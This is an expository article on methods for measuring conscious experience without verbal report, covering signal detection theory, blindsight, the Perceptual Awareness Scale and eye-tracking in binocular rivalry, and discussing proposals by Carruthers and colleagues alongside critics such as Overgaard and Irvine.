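# Measuring conscious experience without verbal report: quality spaces, neural activation spaces and match-to-target tests

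## Awareness, phenomenal qualities and what it takes to measure them

Consciousness science is the part of psychology and neuroscience that studies experiences such as seeing a colour, feeling a pain or hearing a voice. In *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, Browning and Veit (2020) write that the field's most pressing challenge is to find methods that can determine whether consciousness is present and what properties it has. The usual method is to ask people what they experience. For example, an experimenter shows a volunteer a picture, and the volunteer says or presses a key to indicate whether they saw it. This works fairly well with cooperative adults who are awake, but not with newborn babies, octopuses or people in the middle of an ordinary dream. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these reports even when the volunteer is willing and articulate.

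*How to operationalise consciousness* (Carruthers, Carls-Diamante and colleagues, 2019) reviews the existing measures and proposes two new ones that would not rely on a report of the experience. Both are meant mainly to measure what experiences are like, rather than whether a person is conscious of something.

### Two senses of "conscious"

Awareness here means being conscious of something, as opposed to processing it unconsciously. In one kind of word-completion experiment, a computer flashes a word, perhaps "TABLE", for a few hundredths of a second and then covers it with another pattern, a technique psychologists call masking. The screen then shows the letters "TAB", and the participant types an ending. With the right timing, the participant does not notice the flashed word, although it can still influence the ending they type. They are aware of the screen, the keyboard and the three letters,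 but not of the flashed word. The philosopher Ned Block's term "access consciousness" has a similar meaning, but Carruthers and colleagues avoid it because they think its definition assumes too much theory.

The letters that the person does see are white, the screen behind them is black, and a shadow across one corner makes some of them slightly darker than the rest. These are phenomenal qualities, or what the experience is like for the subject, in the phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. We can know that the person saw the letters without knowing how white they looked. Two people can both truthfully say that they saw a word, even if one of them was sitting in glare and saw the letters as a washed-out grey. A yes or no is therefore enough to record awareness, at least in simple cases, but a record of phenomenal qualities has to show how similar an experience is to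 others.

In *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness*, the psychologist Peter White makes a related distinction. He complains that researchers refer to redness when they mean the fact that somebody is conscious of it. Redness is specific to experiences of red, whereas being conscious is common to everything in experience, including sounds and pains. White treats redness as information in the firing of neurons, which can be present before anyone is conscious of it. The first colour-specific cortical responses occur about 60 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and conscious perception of the colour occurs at roughly 150 to 200 milliseconds. If this account is right, finding the brain's code for red is not enough to find an experience of red. Carruthers and colleagues leave open whether phenomenal qualities occur only in states the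 subject is aware of. Their second proposal raises the question again because it looks for an appearance in stimuli that the subject cannot detect.

### Operationalising, reliability and validity

To operationalise something is to state which observable result will count as a measurement of it. A researcher might operationalise hunger as the number of hours since the last meal or as the amount a person eats when given food, and the two definitions can give different results for the same person. In an interview with OUPblog, the consciousness researcher Morten Overgaard said that psychologists sometimes find it hard not to confuse what they are studying with their chosen measure of it.

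In *How can we measure awareness?*, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2015) show that the definition of awareness can decide in advance whether researchers find unconscious perception. If anyone who can tell two stimuli apart counts as aware of them, perception without awareness is impossible by definition, because the ability that demonstrates perception also counts as awareness. If people count as aware only when they say they saw something, unconscious perception is easy to find, since some people who deny seeing anything still guess well. Ideally, a measure of awareness would be exhaustive, registering everything the subject is conscious of, however faintly, and exclusive, registering nothing else. Timmermans and Cleeremans suspect that no measure can be both.

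Psychologists judge a measure by its reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and a valid one measures what its user means it to measure. Validity differs from accuracy, as Michel illustrates with a thermometer in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is inaccurate but still measures temperature. If its mercury rose and fell with its distance from the Eiffel Tower, it would not measure temperature, however consistent its readings.

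Repeating a measurement checks its reliability. Checking its validity usually takes a second, trusted instrument, or a theory that connects the reading with the target, as the theory of heat connects the volume of mercury with temperature. Michel describes the resulting circle, in which good measurement procedures and good theories depend on each other. Physicists took a long time to escape this circle for temperature, and the way out is harder to see for experience. Timmermans and Cleeremans know of no instrument that measures the contents of awareness directly, and of no way to build one. Spener, in *Consciousness, introspection, and subjective measures*, adds that measures based on people's reports do not seem open to validation against an independent measure.

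Agreement between two imperfect measures is some evidence that they are accurate. When a light microscope and an electron microscope show the same structure, the best explanation is that the structure is there. Michel explains why this argument is weaker for consciousness. Many experimenters use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which volunteers rate their experience of a stimulus in four steps, from no experience to a clear image. The ratings rise together with success at telling stimuli apart. Both may follow the degree of awareness. But the visual system may also represent some contents more sharply and strongly than others, which would raise both ratings and performance whatever the degree of awareness. The correlation would look the same either way, so it cannot by itself show that the scale measures awareness.

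In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues further divide validity into four kinds. Construct validity is what Michel has in mind. They consider it especially hard to establish here, because a test may instead be measuring something closely related to consciousness, such as the ability to report. Criterion validity is success in predicting a relevant outcome. For a patient with a brain injury, that outcome can be later recovery, but nobody knows what it would be for an infant or an octopus. Face validity is agreement with ordinary judgement about who is conscious. Content validity is coverage of every aspect of the test's target. Measures of phenomenal qualities need content validity because they are supposed to reveal what it is like to be the subject. They therefore face a stricter demand than measures of awareness, which only detect whether the subject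 is conscious.

### Without words and without any report

A report is any deliberate signal by which a subject tells the experimenter about an experience, such as a spoken sentence or a press on the key that stands for "I saw it". Spener likewise counts verbal and non-verbal responses together, provided that subjects give them under explicit instructions to supply certain information. Whether they speak or press a key, subjects have to judge what they experienced, decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a yes (psychologists call this standard the criterion), remember the instructions and act. Replacing speech with a key press doesn't remove the earlier steps or the errors that can occur in them. White mentions an informal survey, published by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme in 2006, of the behaviour that cognitive psychologists accept as evidence of conscious experience. Verbal report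 came first and yes/no detection second, and White treats both as deliberate ways of conveying what one is conscious of.

"Without verbal report" can mean two things. A *wordless* measure uses no language but may rely on deliberate signals, while a *report-free* measure doesn't require the person to signal anything about the experience. Eye movements, like other movements, can provide either kind of measure, depending on how they are used. If each eye receives a different picture, perception tends to alternate between the two, an effect called binocular rivalry. Certain eye movements change along with perception, so an experimenter who records them can infer which picture the person sees without being told. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can also flick their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand, which is a wordless report made during the dream.

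Pressing a key also need not be a report. In a reaction-time experiment, the researcher may care only how quickly the finger moves. The second proposal of Carruthers and colleagues is a borderline case. Subjects look at two striped patches, pick the one with the higher contrast and indicate which way its stripes tilt. The task is report-free in that they never describe how either patch looks. But they must understand an instruction and respond deliberately, so the task in this form can't be used with an octopus. The first proposal, if it ever worked, would require only a recording of brain activity.

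### Overgaard's objection

Some researchers doubt that experience can be observed from the outside. Overgaard (2015), in *Consciousness research methods*, described an "observational hard problem": "there seems no way to observe subjective experience by way of objective methods". The name echoes philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why experience occurs at all. Carruthers and colleagues quote the passage as an example of the belief that operationalising consciousness is an impossible dream, and call the concern hugely overstated.

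That reply is a little unfair to Overgaard. In *On the theoretical and methodological foundations for a science of consciousness*, Overgaard (2003) rejected the arguments that consciousness lies beyond empirical study and proposed introspection, meaning people's examination of their own experience, as the indispensable means of studying it. Overgaard's claim, narrower than the reply suggests, is that only the person who has an experience can access it, so science must study it through that person.

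Carruthers and colleagues reply that if no objective method can observe experiences, then some facts about them are accessible only to the subject. The reply also requires an unstated premise, that physical facts are not private in this way. Those facts about experience would then not be physical, which is dualism, the view that mind and matter are different in kind. Carruthers and colleagues do not regard dualism as a serious option, and add that even if it were, researchers should not build it into their methods. Here they rely on work by Schier, one of the group, who argues in *Subjectivity, Multiple Drafts and the Inconceivability of Zombies and the Inverted Spectrum* (2016) that, given the limits that physics puts on cognitive systems, nobody can really conceive of a "zombie", a physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences.

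Carruthers and colleagues' reply to Overgaard is weakest where it moves from what people can observe to what exists. Mandik and Weisberg, in *Type-Q Materialism*, say that contemporary dualists make a similar inference, from a gap in knowledge to a gap in reality. Carruthers and colleagues accept the inference and argue that because dualism is false, there can be no gap in observation. Many materialists reject the inference. One standard materialist response, set out in Weisberg's *The zombie's cogito* (2011), grants that zombies are conceivable and denies only that they are possible. Such a materialist can hold that an experience is a brain state and that the person in that state knows it in a way no observer can share. This position agrees with Overgaard without being dualist. The reply does challenge anyone who believes that experiences are physical but assumes, without further argument,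 that they cannot be physically measured. It does not refute Overgaard or show which physical facts a researcher should look for.

The dispute may also matter less than it seems, because people can measure something without observing it directly, as they measure temperature with a thermometer. Even a dualist could infer experiences from brain activity if regular laws connected the two. The practical difficulty is finding out how they are connected, and on this Overgaard has a better argument, to which the charge of dualism does not apply. In *The Status and Future of Consciousness Research*, Overgaard (2017) points out that researchers have to calibrate an objective measure against something before they can treat it as a sign of consciousness. They typically calibrate it against reports, which brings back the weaknesses of reports that they wanted to avoid. For example, eye movements in binocular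 rivalry became informative only after people had said which picture they saw while a machine tracked their eyes, so the method depends on reports even when a particular trial does not use them.

Carruthers and colleagues also note that different measures of awareness give different results, as do different ways of collecting reports. This suggests to them that subjects have no more direct access to their own experiences than observers do, which would make reports one instrument among several. They may be right, but the measures could also disagree because they are measuring different things.

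### The two proposals and the case for combining measures

The first proposal compares a quality space with an activation space. In a quality space, experiences lie closer together the more similar they seem to the subject. In an activation space, each point is a pattern of neural activity, and similar patterns lie close together. If experiences are properties of such patterns, the two spaces should match. Enough matches in people who can report would, on this view, justify using the activation space alone where there is no report. Carruthers and colleagues think this prediction is testable in principle, but that neuroscience currently lacks the techniques. The second proposal, the match-to-target test, builds on the finding that attention makes a visible pattern look higher in contrast. If attention had the same effect on patterns that masking had made undetectable, that would be some evidence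 of appearances without awareness. They consider this test difficult but possible.

They do not think either method is superior to asking people. They argue for pluralism because every measure has weaknesses, and if the weaknesses differ, they may cancel out. How much combining tests helps depends on whether their mistakes are related. If three tests each give the wrong verdict in one case out of five, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong when all three fail or exactly two do. This happens in 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104 of cases, or about one in ten. If the three always fail together, the vote is wrong in one case out of five, so the second and third tests add nothing. Tests that researchers have calibrated against the same reports risk sharing mistakes in this way.

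The measures may also not agree closely enough to combine. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine, whose work Carruthers and colleagues discuss, sees no interesting convergence among measures of consciousness and suspects that they may not be tracking a single phenomenon. In her later *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports*, she treats introspective reports as measurements and doubts that they can provide strong evidence. Overgaard accepts that combining methods is probably necessary, but notes that some methods link visual consciousness to activity at the front of the brain and others mainly to activity further back. Carruthers and colleagues answer that measures may still converge outside fringe cases, and that where they disagree, awareness may consist of several functions that people had wrongly taken for one.

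Bayne and colleagues propose a procedure for combining tests, the iterative natural kind strategy. Brown, Paul and Birch summarise it in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Researchers begin with every test that has some face validity, look for clusters among the results and for mechanisms that would explain them, revise the set of tests accordingly, and repeat. The procedure can start without a perfect measure, but it needs tests whose errors have different sources. The neural map and the match-to-target test make a reasonable pair in this respect, because the neural map depends on people's similarity judgements to establish the match in the first place, while the match-to-target test relies on the assumption that a shift in people's choices reflects a change in how something looks rather than a change in unconscious processing.

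## How measures based on report work and where they fail

Suppose a computer shows a volunteer a faint striped patch for 30 milliseconds and then covers it with a mask. Researchers have five main ways to test whether the volunteer was aware of the stripes, which differ in what they use as the sign of awareness.

### The main tools

The simplest measure based on report is yes/no detection. The volunteer answers "seen" or "unseen", and the experimenter treats "seen" as the sign of awareness. A volunteer with only a vague impression still has to pick one.

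The four steps of the Perceptual Awareness Scale make it easier to report vague impressions. Ramsøy and Overgaard developed it in 2004 by flashing simple shapes for 16 to 192 milliseconds and letting volunteers invent their own categories for how clearly they saw them. The volunteers settled on "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". Researchers commonly count any rating above the lowest as awareness.

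Boone (2013), in *Operationalizing Consciousness*, explains why the middle categories matter. Ramsøy and Overgaard's volunteers identified the shapes no better than chance after answering "not seen", but did better than chance after answering "weak glimpse". Suppose a volunteer choosing between two shapes is right on 50% of "not seen" trials and 70% of an equal number of "weak glimpse" trials. A researcher who counts both as "unseen" will find 60% accuracy and may conclude that the volunteer perceived the shapes unconsciously, even though the volunteer glimpsed something on half of those trials. Boone concedes that people given only two answers may not merge the categories this neatly.

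A reported glimpse can also lead researchers to overestimate what a person was conscious of. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, describe the "criterion content fallacy", the mistake of concluding that people were conscious of the feature under test because they were conscious of something. In an experiment on the tilt of stripes, a volunteer who noticed a flicker but no stripes can honestly report a weak glimpse without having been aware of the tilt.

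With confidence ratings, volunteers first guess which way the stripes tilt and then say how sure they are. Researchers take higher confidence after right answers than after wrong ones as a sign of awareness. If volunteers guess well but are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, researchers conclude that they used information they were not aware of. Confidence doesn't always match experience, though, since people sometimes see something and doubt themselves, or feel sure without having seen anything.

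Wagering replaces the rating with a bet. Persaud and colleagues, who introduced it in 2007, hoped that money would encourage people to act on weak hunches. However, many people dislike losing more than they like winning. Someone with a 60% chance of being right who can bet £1 or £2 wins an average of 40 pence with the larger bet and 20 pence with the smaller one. But if losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning one feels good, both bets feel like losses and the smaller one feels less bad, so this person will bet low however well they saw the stripes.

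In 2010, Sandberg and colleagues compared these three scales using the same masked images. Ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale tracked performance most closely, then confidence ratings, then wagers. Wierzchoń and colleagues later found that the awareness scale did best only when people gave their ratings after identifying the image. When they rated first, confidence ratings did better. Jimenez and colleagues think this suggests that people draw on knowledge of their own response when they rate their experience. Both comparisons assume that a better measure of awareness tracks performance more closely, which is disputed.

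Psychologists call all of these "subjective measures" because the volunteer judges their own experience or knowledge. Forced choice is the main objective measure. The volunteer has to pick "left" or "right", or say which of two time intervals contained the patch, and isn't allowed to answer "I saw nothing". The experimenter treats performance above chance as the sign of awareness.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

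The psychologist Charles Eriksen argued in the 1950s that a report of seeing nothing might show only that a person was cautious. Signal detection theory separates caution from the ability to detect a stimulus. It assumes that every trial produces some internal evidence of a stimulus, even a blank trial, because of random activity in the nervous system. The amounts of evidence form one bell curve for blank trials and another, further up the scale, for trials with a stimulus. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, or d′. The person says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds their criterion, which is higher when they are more cautious.

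Let d′ be 1, so that the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on stimulus trials. A neutral criterion lies halfway between, at 0.5. The evidence exceeds it on 69% of stimulus trials, which are hits, and on 31% of blank trials, which are false alarms. If the person adopts a strict criterion of 1.5, hits fall to 31% and false alarms to 7%. To recover the sensitivity, the researcher converts each percentage into a position on a standard bell curve (its z-score) and subtracts:

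- neutral criterion: d′ = z(0.69) − z(0.31) = 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1
- strict criterion: d′ = z(0.31) − z(0.07) = −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1

The strict person reports the stimulus less than half as often, although they are just as good at telling it from a blank screen.

In an example from Irvine, people report the word "shit" less often than the word "shot" under identical masking. This is probably because they want to be more certain before saying a rude word to an experimenter, not because the word is harder to see. Rewards and punishments for particular answers also shift this criterion.

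Forced choice largely avoids this problem. If the stimulus appears in one of two intervals, the person can pick the one that gave more evidence, without deciding whether either gave enough for a "yes". With a d′ of 1, they will be right about 76% of the time, whether their yes/no criterion is neutral or strict. The task still affects the result, however. For example, Timmermans and Cleeremans report that d′ for a masked stimulus fell when volunteers had to divide their attention between it and the target that followed.

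Signal detection theory also leaves open where on the scale of evidence experience begins. The strict person may have had the same experiences as the neutral person but not reported the fainter ones, or may have had fewer experiences. Both possibilities fit the same hits and false alarms.

### How the criterion distorts brain measurements

Many brain studies sort trials by the volunteer's answer and then compare activity on "seen" and "unseen" trials, so the volunteer's criterion affects the results. In the example above, the evidence on stimulus trials averages 1 overall. With the neutral criterion, it averages 1.51 on "seen" trials and −0.14 on "unseen" ones. With the strict criterion, the averages are 2.14 and 0.49. Both rise because the stricter criterion moves trials with middling evidence from the "seen" group, where they were the weakest, to the "unseen" group, where they are the strongest.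 If brain activity follows the evidence, a researcher will find more "conscious" and more "unconscious" processing under the strict criterion, even though the brain responds to the stimulus exactly as before.

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues tested this prediction with electrical recordings from the scalp in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025). Sixteen volunteers watched a rapid stream of line patterns, one of which sometimes contained a square, and pressed a button when they saw the square. In some blocks, an unpleasant tone and a small fine followed every miss, which encouraged people to report a square. In others, the same penalties followed false alarms. The criterion moved from −0.30 to 0.73, on a scale where zero is neutral and positive values are strict. Sensitivity changed much less, from 2.12 to 2.39.

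The researchers trained a computer program to detect from the recordings whether a square had appeared. On sorted trials, the program did better when volunteers were strict, at 266 and 430 milliseconds after the pattern but not at 137. On unsorted trials, the same program did no better when they were strict, so the sorting had produced the earlier difference.

Another 26 volunteers did the task with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, under instructions to rate what they actually experienced. Their criterion still shifted, from −0.59 to 0.60. The distortion mainly affected "seen" trials, whereas in the first experiment it had affected "unseen" ones. Simulations suggested that the difference in sensitivity between the two experiments could explain this. Researchers therefore can't remove the distortion by subtracting a standard correction.

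Two of the scale's leading proponents, Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), argue in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* that punishment would disrupt almost any psychological test. For example, people fined for giving extraverted answers on a personality questionnaire would look like introverts. They also object that the instructions told volunteers to press 0 only if "100% convinced" that there was no square, which is a question about confidence, and they deny having claimed that the scale was immune to shifts in criterion. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*, answer that their feedback was truthful, that similar shifts occur without punishment when targets become more or less frequent, and that a confound remains a problem even when it is acknowledged.

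Sandberg and Overgaard are right that the experiment doesn't measure how large the distortion is in ordinary use. The distortion also does little harm to studies that test only whether brain activity differs between clearer and fainter experiences. But it is a serious problem for studies that treat the remaining activity on "unseen" trials as unconscious processing, because participants with a strict criterion will report "unseen" on many trials with strong signals.

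### Two thresholds

In 1884 Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested themselves by pressing on a finger twice with slightly different force and trying to say which pressure was heavier. They guessed better than chance even when they felt no preference for either answer. In 1898 Boris Sidis found that people standing too far from a card to read it could still guess better than chance whether it showed a letter or a digit.

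Merikle and Cheesman later named the two limits involved. The subjective threshold is the stimulus level at which people claim they can't detect the stimulus better than chance. The objective threshold is the level at which their performance really is at chance. The objective threshold is usually lower, although Jimenez and colleagues mention experiments in which the two coincided. Most of the argument about unconscious perception concerns stimuli that fall between them.

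Subjective measures are more likely to be exclusive, since people seldom claim to see things they processed only unconsciously. But they may not be exhaustive, because a cautious person leaves out faint experiences. Objective measures are more likely to be exhaustive, since even a faint experience should improve a person's guesses. Unconscious processing could improve the guesses too, though, so these measures may not be exclusive. Timmermans and Cleeremans add that reports aren't perfectly exclusive either, since somebody who says they saw a square may be drawing partly on information they were never conscious of. Using both kinds of task together doesn't produce a measure that is both exclusive and exhaustive, because when a stimulus falls between the subjective and objective thresholds, the researcher still has to decide which measure to believe.

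### Blindsight

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips discusses the most studied patient, GY. He lost nearly all of this area on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. GY says he has lost all the vision to his right, and that he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. When experimenters flash a bright light in most parts of that region, he reports seeing nothing. Yet when they make him guess which way something is moving there, he can be right almost every time.

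On the usual interpretation, GY's reports are correct and he discriminates without awareness. Forced choice is then not exclusive, because it registers processing he is not conscious of. Phillips thinks that GY has conscious vision in the damaged region but doesn't acknowledge it, because it is so degraded and his criterion is so strict. In that case, his reports are not exhaustive. Researchers would need to know which interpretation is right before they could use blindsight to choose between the measures.

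Signal detection theory shows that Phillips's interpretation is at least possible. A patient with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 4 would say "seen" on only about 2% of trials with a stimulus. In a two-interval test, where he picks the interval with more evidence, he would be right 92% of the time.

Another patient, GR, provides some support. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested whether her vision was unconscious or conscious but severely degraded, using both a yes/no report and the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Boone compares the results as follows.

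| Part of the visual field | Report | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | "Seen" | 7 of 7 |
| Damaged | "Clear image" | 6 of 7 |
| Damaged | "Unseen" | 12 of 26 |
| Damaged | All three lower ratings | 11 of 26 |
| Intact | "Seen" | 27 of 27 |
| Intact | "Clear image" or "almost clear image" | 29 of 30 |

GR seems to have used "seen" only for clear images in the damaged part of her visual field, but also for almost clear images in the intact part. Boone infers that GR used a stricter criterion where her vision was damaged, as Phillips's account would predict. But this is one patient with 33 trials in each condition, and the counts come from separate sets of trials, so their match could be partly luck.

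The best evidence on the other side comes from Azzopardi and Cowey, who tested GY in 1997. A strict but steady criterion reduces the number of yes answers without lowering d′, so yes/no detection and forced choice should give the same sensitivity. But for stationary stimuli, GY's sensitivity was lower in yes/no detection than in forced choice. Phillips answers that GY's criterion is unstable for such stimuli, which could produce this difference. If a person's criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1 is measured as about 0.7 in yes/no detection and as 1 in forced choice. Phillips then has to explain why the criterion varies for stationary stimuli in particular, and attributes this to the strange and degraded character of GY's vision.

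Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli. They argue that in other cases awareness is clearly worse than expected from the patient's visual sensitivity, and that this relative loss is what makes blindsight important. They point out that a shift in criterion may sometimes be a change in perception. If so, showing that GY has a strict criterion would not show that he has experiences he fails to report.

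### Theories on which awareness only broadcasts a content

Some theories of awareness seem to make an exclusive measure, one that registers only conscious content, unattainable even in principle. *How to operationalise consciousness* introduces the argument with an example from hearing. We locate a sound partly by the tiny delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. We don't hear the delay, but our experience of the sound's location still carries information about it. Conscious experience always contains some information from earlier unconscious processing. An exclusive measure therefore requires conscious content to differ in some way from unconscious content.

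On global workspace theory and several of its rivals, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, for example to memory, planning and speech, and the content itself need not change. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares this to fame. A singer who becomes famous is still the same singer, and the content "tilted left" may stay the same when the brain broadcasts it. A task that tests only whether the brain has registered "tilted left" will give the same result before and after the broadcast. On the philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory, attention binds separate signals about colour, shape and motion into a single object. Awareness then changes the content, and a task that requires the bound object could be one that can be passed only with awareness.

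I think the broadcasting theories rule out only one kind of exclusive measure. If they are right, researchers can't recognise awareness by its content, but a test could look for the broadcast instead, by checking whether a person can use the tilt to speak, to remember and to follow a new instruction. Supporters of these theories would then have to specify how widely a content must be available before it counts as conscious. Carruthers and colleagues ask them for more specific predictions about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

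### Showing that somebody was unaware

A researcher who accepts forced choice as the standard still has to show that people performed at chance. Researchers usually run a significance test, which measures how surprising the results would be if everybody were guessing. A significant result is evidence that people were not just guessing. A non-significant result may mean that they were guessing, or that the experiment was too small to reveal a slight ability.

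Tests can easily miss slight abilities. Suppose that 21 people each complete 100 trials and that their true accuracy is 52%. Chance alone typically moves the group's average by about one percentage point, so the test will miss the effect roughly half the time. Finkbeiner and Coltheart, whose figures Carruthers and colleagues quote, calculated how many trials would bring the risk of a miss below 5%. With 21 subjects, each would need about 570 trials if true accuracy is 52%, and about 2,300 if it is 51%. Halving the margin above chance quadruples the number of trials needed because random error shrinks with the square root of that number. At one trial every three seconds, 2,300 trials would take each person almost two hours.

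Some researchers instead keep only the participants who scored at or below chance. This doesn't solve the problem, because some of those people could see the stimulus a little but scored low through bad luck. On a second test their scores would tend to rise.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, so it can provide evidence for chance performance as well as against it. Suppose that somebody gets 52 out of 100 right. If the alternative to guessing is that an aware person would get 60% right, the data are about 3.4 times as probable under guessing. If the alternative is 52%, the data are almost equally probable under both hypotheses. The researcher therefore has to predict in advance how well an aware person would do, and the conclusion depends on that prediction being accurate.

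Rouder and colleagues' "mass at chance" model assumes that everyone whose underlying ability falls below a threshold performs at exactly 50%, and it estimates which participants belong to that group. Standard signal detection theory has no such threshold. It treats evidence as continuous, so even a very weak stimulus helps a little. Studies using the model have found moderately strong evidence that stimuli can influence people who are at chance in identifying them. The model gives better evidence of chance performance than a non-significant result does, but it still takes chance performance as the mark of unawareness, and it depends on the threshold being real.

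### Irvine's argument that no bias-free standard is available

Researchers can't use better statistics to determine how much evidence a person should have before saying "seen". Irvine considers three ways of finding an unbiased standard and argues that none of them works.

Researchers could derive the standard for calibrating reports from a theory of consciousness, but they don't share one. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found at least 29 theories in the literature from 2007 to 2017, each with its own conception of what needed explaining. Researchers could instead use a measure that is already free of bias. Forced choice is the obvious candidate, but using it this way assumes that anyone who can discriminate a stimulus is aware of it, which is the point in dispute over blindsight. They could also look for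 agreement among several imperfect measures, but Irvine doubts they will find it.

Carruthers and colleagues reply that researchers can state their assumptions openly and then judge each theory together with its measures, by how coherent the combination is and how well it fits the data. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) brought together 32 researchers with different theoretical views to seek common rules. The group agreed on ten recommendations, each supported by at least two thirds of its members, and left nine issues open. For their experiments, they count a stimulus as consciously processed if the person has an experience of its critical content that they could report if asked.

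Rules like these make studies easier to compare, and researchers can follow them without first settling which theory is right. They do not supply the standard that Irvine says is missing, because the group adopted its definition by agreement and took no position on whether people have experiences they cannot report. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, expects deep disagreement to continue even if everyone follows the recommendations. Irvine's argument still allows some measures to be better than others. For example, a scale can be improved to miss fewer faint experiences, even if nobody can prove that it detects them all.

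### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts reports for a different reason. He argues that even people who are trying to be accurate make large mistakes about their current experience, across all the senses and under good conditions. His best-known example is peripheral vision. Sharp vision extends only one or two degrees from the point a person is looking at, yet many people believe they see a wide area in sharp detail and vivid colour. People also disagree about whether thoughts have a feel of their own, apart from any accompanying images or inner speech, and about whether they experience things they aren't attending to. If their experiences are alike in these respects, some of them must be wrong.

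The peripheral vision example assumes that people experience no more detail than they can pick out in tests. The tests show that people can't pick out fine detail away from the centre of their gaze, but they could still be right that the whole scene seems sharp to them, even though their eyes don't supply the detail. To rule this out, Schwitzgebel needs a way of checking experience other than the report he is criticising.

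Carruthers and colleagues accept that introspection is fallible but point to areas where it has worked well. People give consistent judgements about which colours look alike, and research suggests that they can describe the steps they take in solving a problem. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, distrusted casual self-reflection and wanted immediate reports of experiences that an experimenter could reproduce with controlled stimuli. Modern researchers do much the same when they show people the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and ask which line looks longer.

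This reply is convincing for simple comparisons between things in front of a person. It gives much less support to claims about what all of one's experience is like, or to a single report of having seen nothing, where the criterion matters most. Dream reports are even harder to trust, because the dreamer usually has to wake up and remember the dream first. Asking people which of two colours looks more like a third avoids several of these difficulties, since they don't have to name the experience, remember it for long or decide whether it was strong enough to count.

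## Inferring what is seen from eye movements, pupils and reaction times

Tracking the eyes during binocular rivalry is a no-report paradigm, an experiment that infers what somebody experiences from a bodily or neural sign, without asking them during the trial. To build one, researchers choose a display whose appearance changes while the image stays the same. They look for a sign that changes whenever people say the appearance has changed, then use that sign instead of asking.

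Such experiments could reveal visual experience in monkeys and in patients who can't press a key. Brain scans pick up activity involved in reporting as well as in seeing, and in people who can report what they see, the experiments help to separate the two.

### Choosing a display

Most of these experiments use rivalry. In one version, a volunteer wears glasses with one red and one green lens and looks at a red house superimposed on a green face, so that one eye receives the house and the other the face. The volunteer sees each picture for a few seconds at a time, with brief patchy mixtures in between. Block's *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* gives the prevailing explanation, which is that neurons representing the house and neurons representing the face inhibit each other. Random activity lets one group dominate until it weakens and the other takes over. Because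 the image never changes, brain activity that changes with these switches can't be a simple response to the image.

Early studies trained monkeys to report what they saw by releasing a lever. *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (Paßler, 2023) cites results in which the activity of about 20% of cells in the primary visual cortex followed what the monkey perceived, compared with up to 90% in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that responds to objects and faces. But the monkeys were reporting throughout, so some of the activity could have come from deciding what to report.

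### Finding a sign and dropping the report

When people watch a moving pattern, their eyes drift along with it and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If stripes move left in one eye and right in the other, the slow drift follows the direction the person sees.

Fujiwara, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, checked this reflex against key presses in 39 people with Parkinson's disease and 29 people of similar age without it. Each trial lasted two seconds. In half of the trials, the stripes moved in opposite directions in the two eyes. In the other half, they moved in the same direction, so the researchers knew the right answer. They removed blinks and fast jumps from the eye recordings and measured the speed of the remaining drift. The drift revealed the perceived direction sooner than the key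 presses did, and about as reliably in the patients as in the others. However, the researchers had to exclude 17 of the 39 patients, nine of them because of poor key-press data. They could therefore check the reflex only in people who reported fairly well, although the method is most needed for people who report badly.

In a brain-scanning study published in 2014, Frässle and colleagues used nystagmus and pupil size to infer which of two rival pictures a person was seeing. When the pictures differ in brightness, pupil size varies with the brightness of the one the person sees. *Tracking rivalry with neural rhythms* (Laukkonen, Lewis-Healey and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy of the nystagmus method at about 88%. Volunteers in the 2014 study either reported the switches between pictures or simply watched. The researchers compared brain activity during rivalry with activity during a "replay",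 in which the picture on the screen really did change. Earlier studies had found stronger frontal and parietal activity during rivalry than during replay, and some researchers had concluded that these regions make visual contents conscious.

When the volunteers only watched, the activity linked to switches was weaker overall. According to *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022), it disappeared in the middle frontal gyrus on both sides of the brain. Frässle and colleagues concluded that the frontal activity came from reporting and introspection. Naber, who worked on the study, later described the frontal signals as "strongly diminished" in a commentary with Brascamp, *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (2015).

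Comparing rivalry with replay limits what this result can show. Block points out that people see the same things in both, so subtracting one from the other also removes the activity for what they see. The remaining activity relates to the spontaneous switch. So the frontal lobe could still contribute to the experience of the stripes even if it has little to do with starting a switch.

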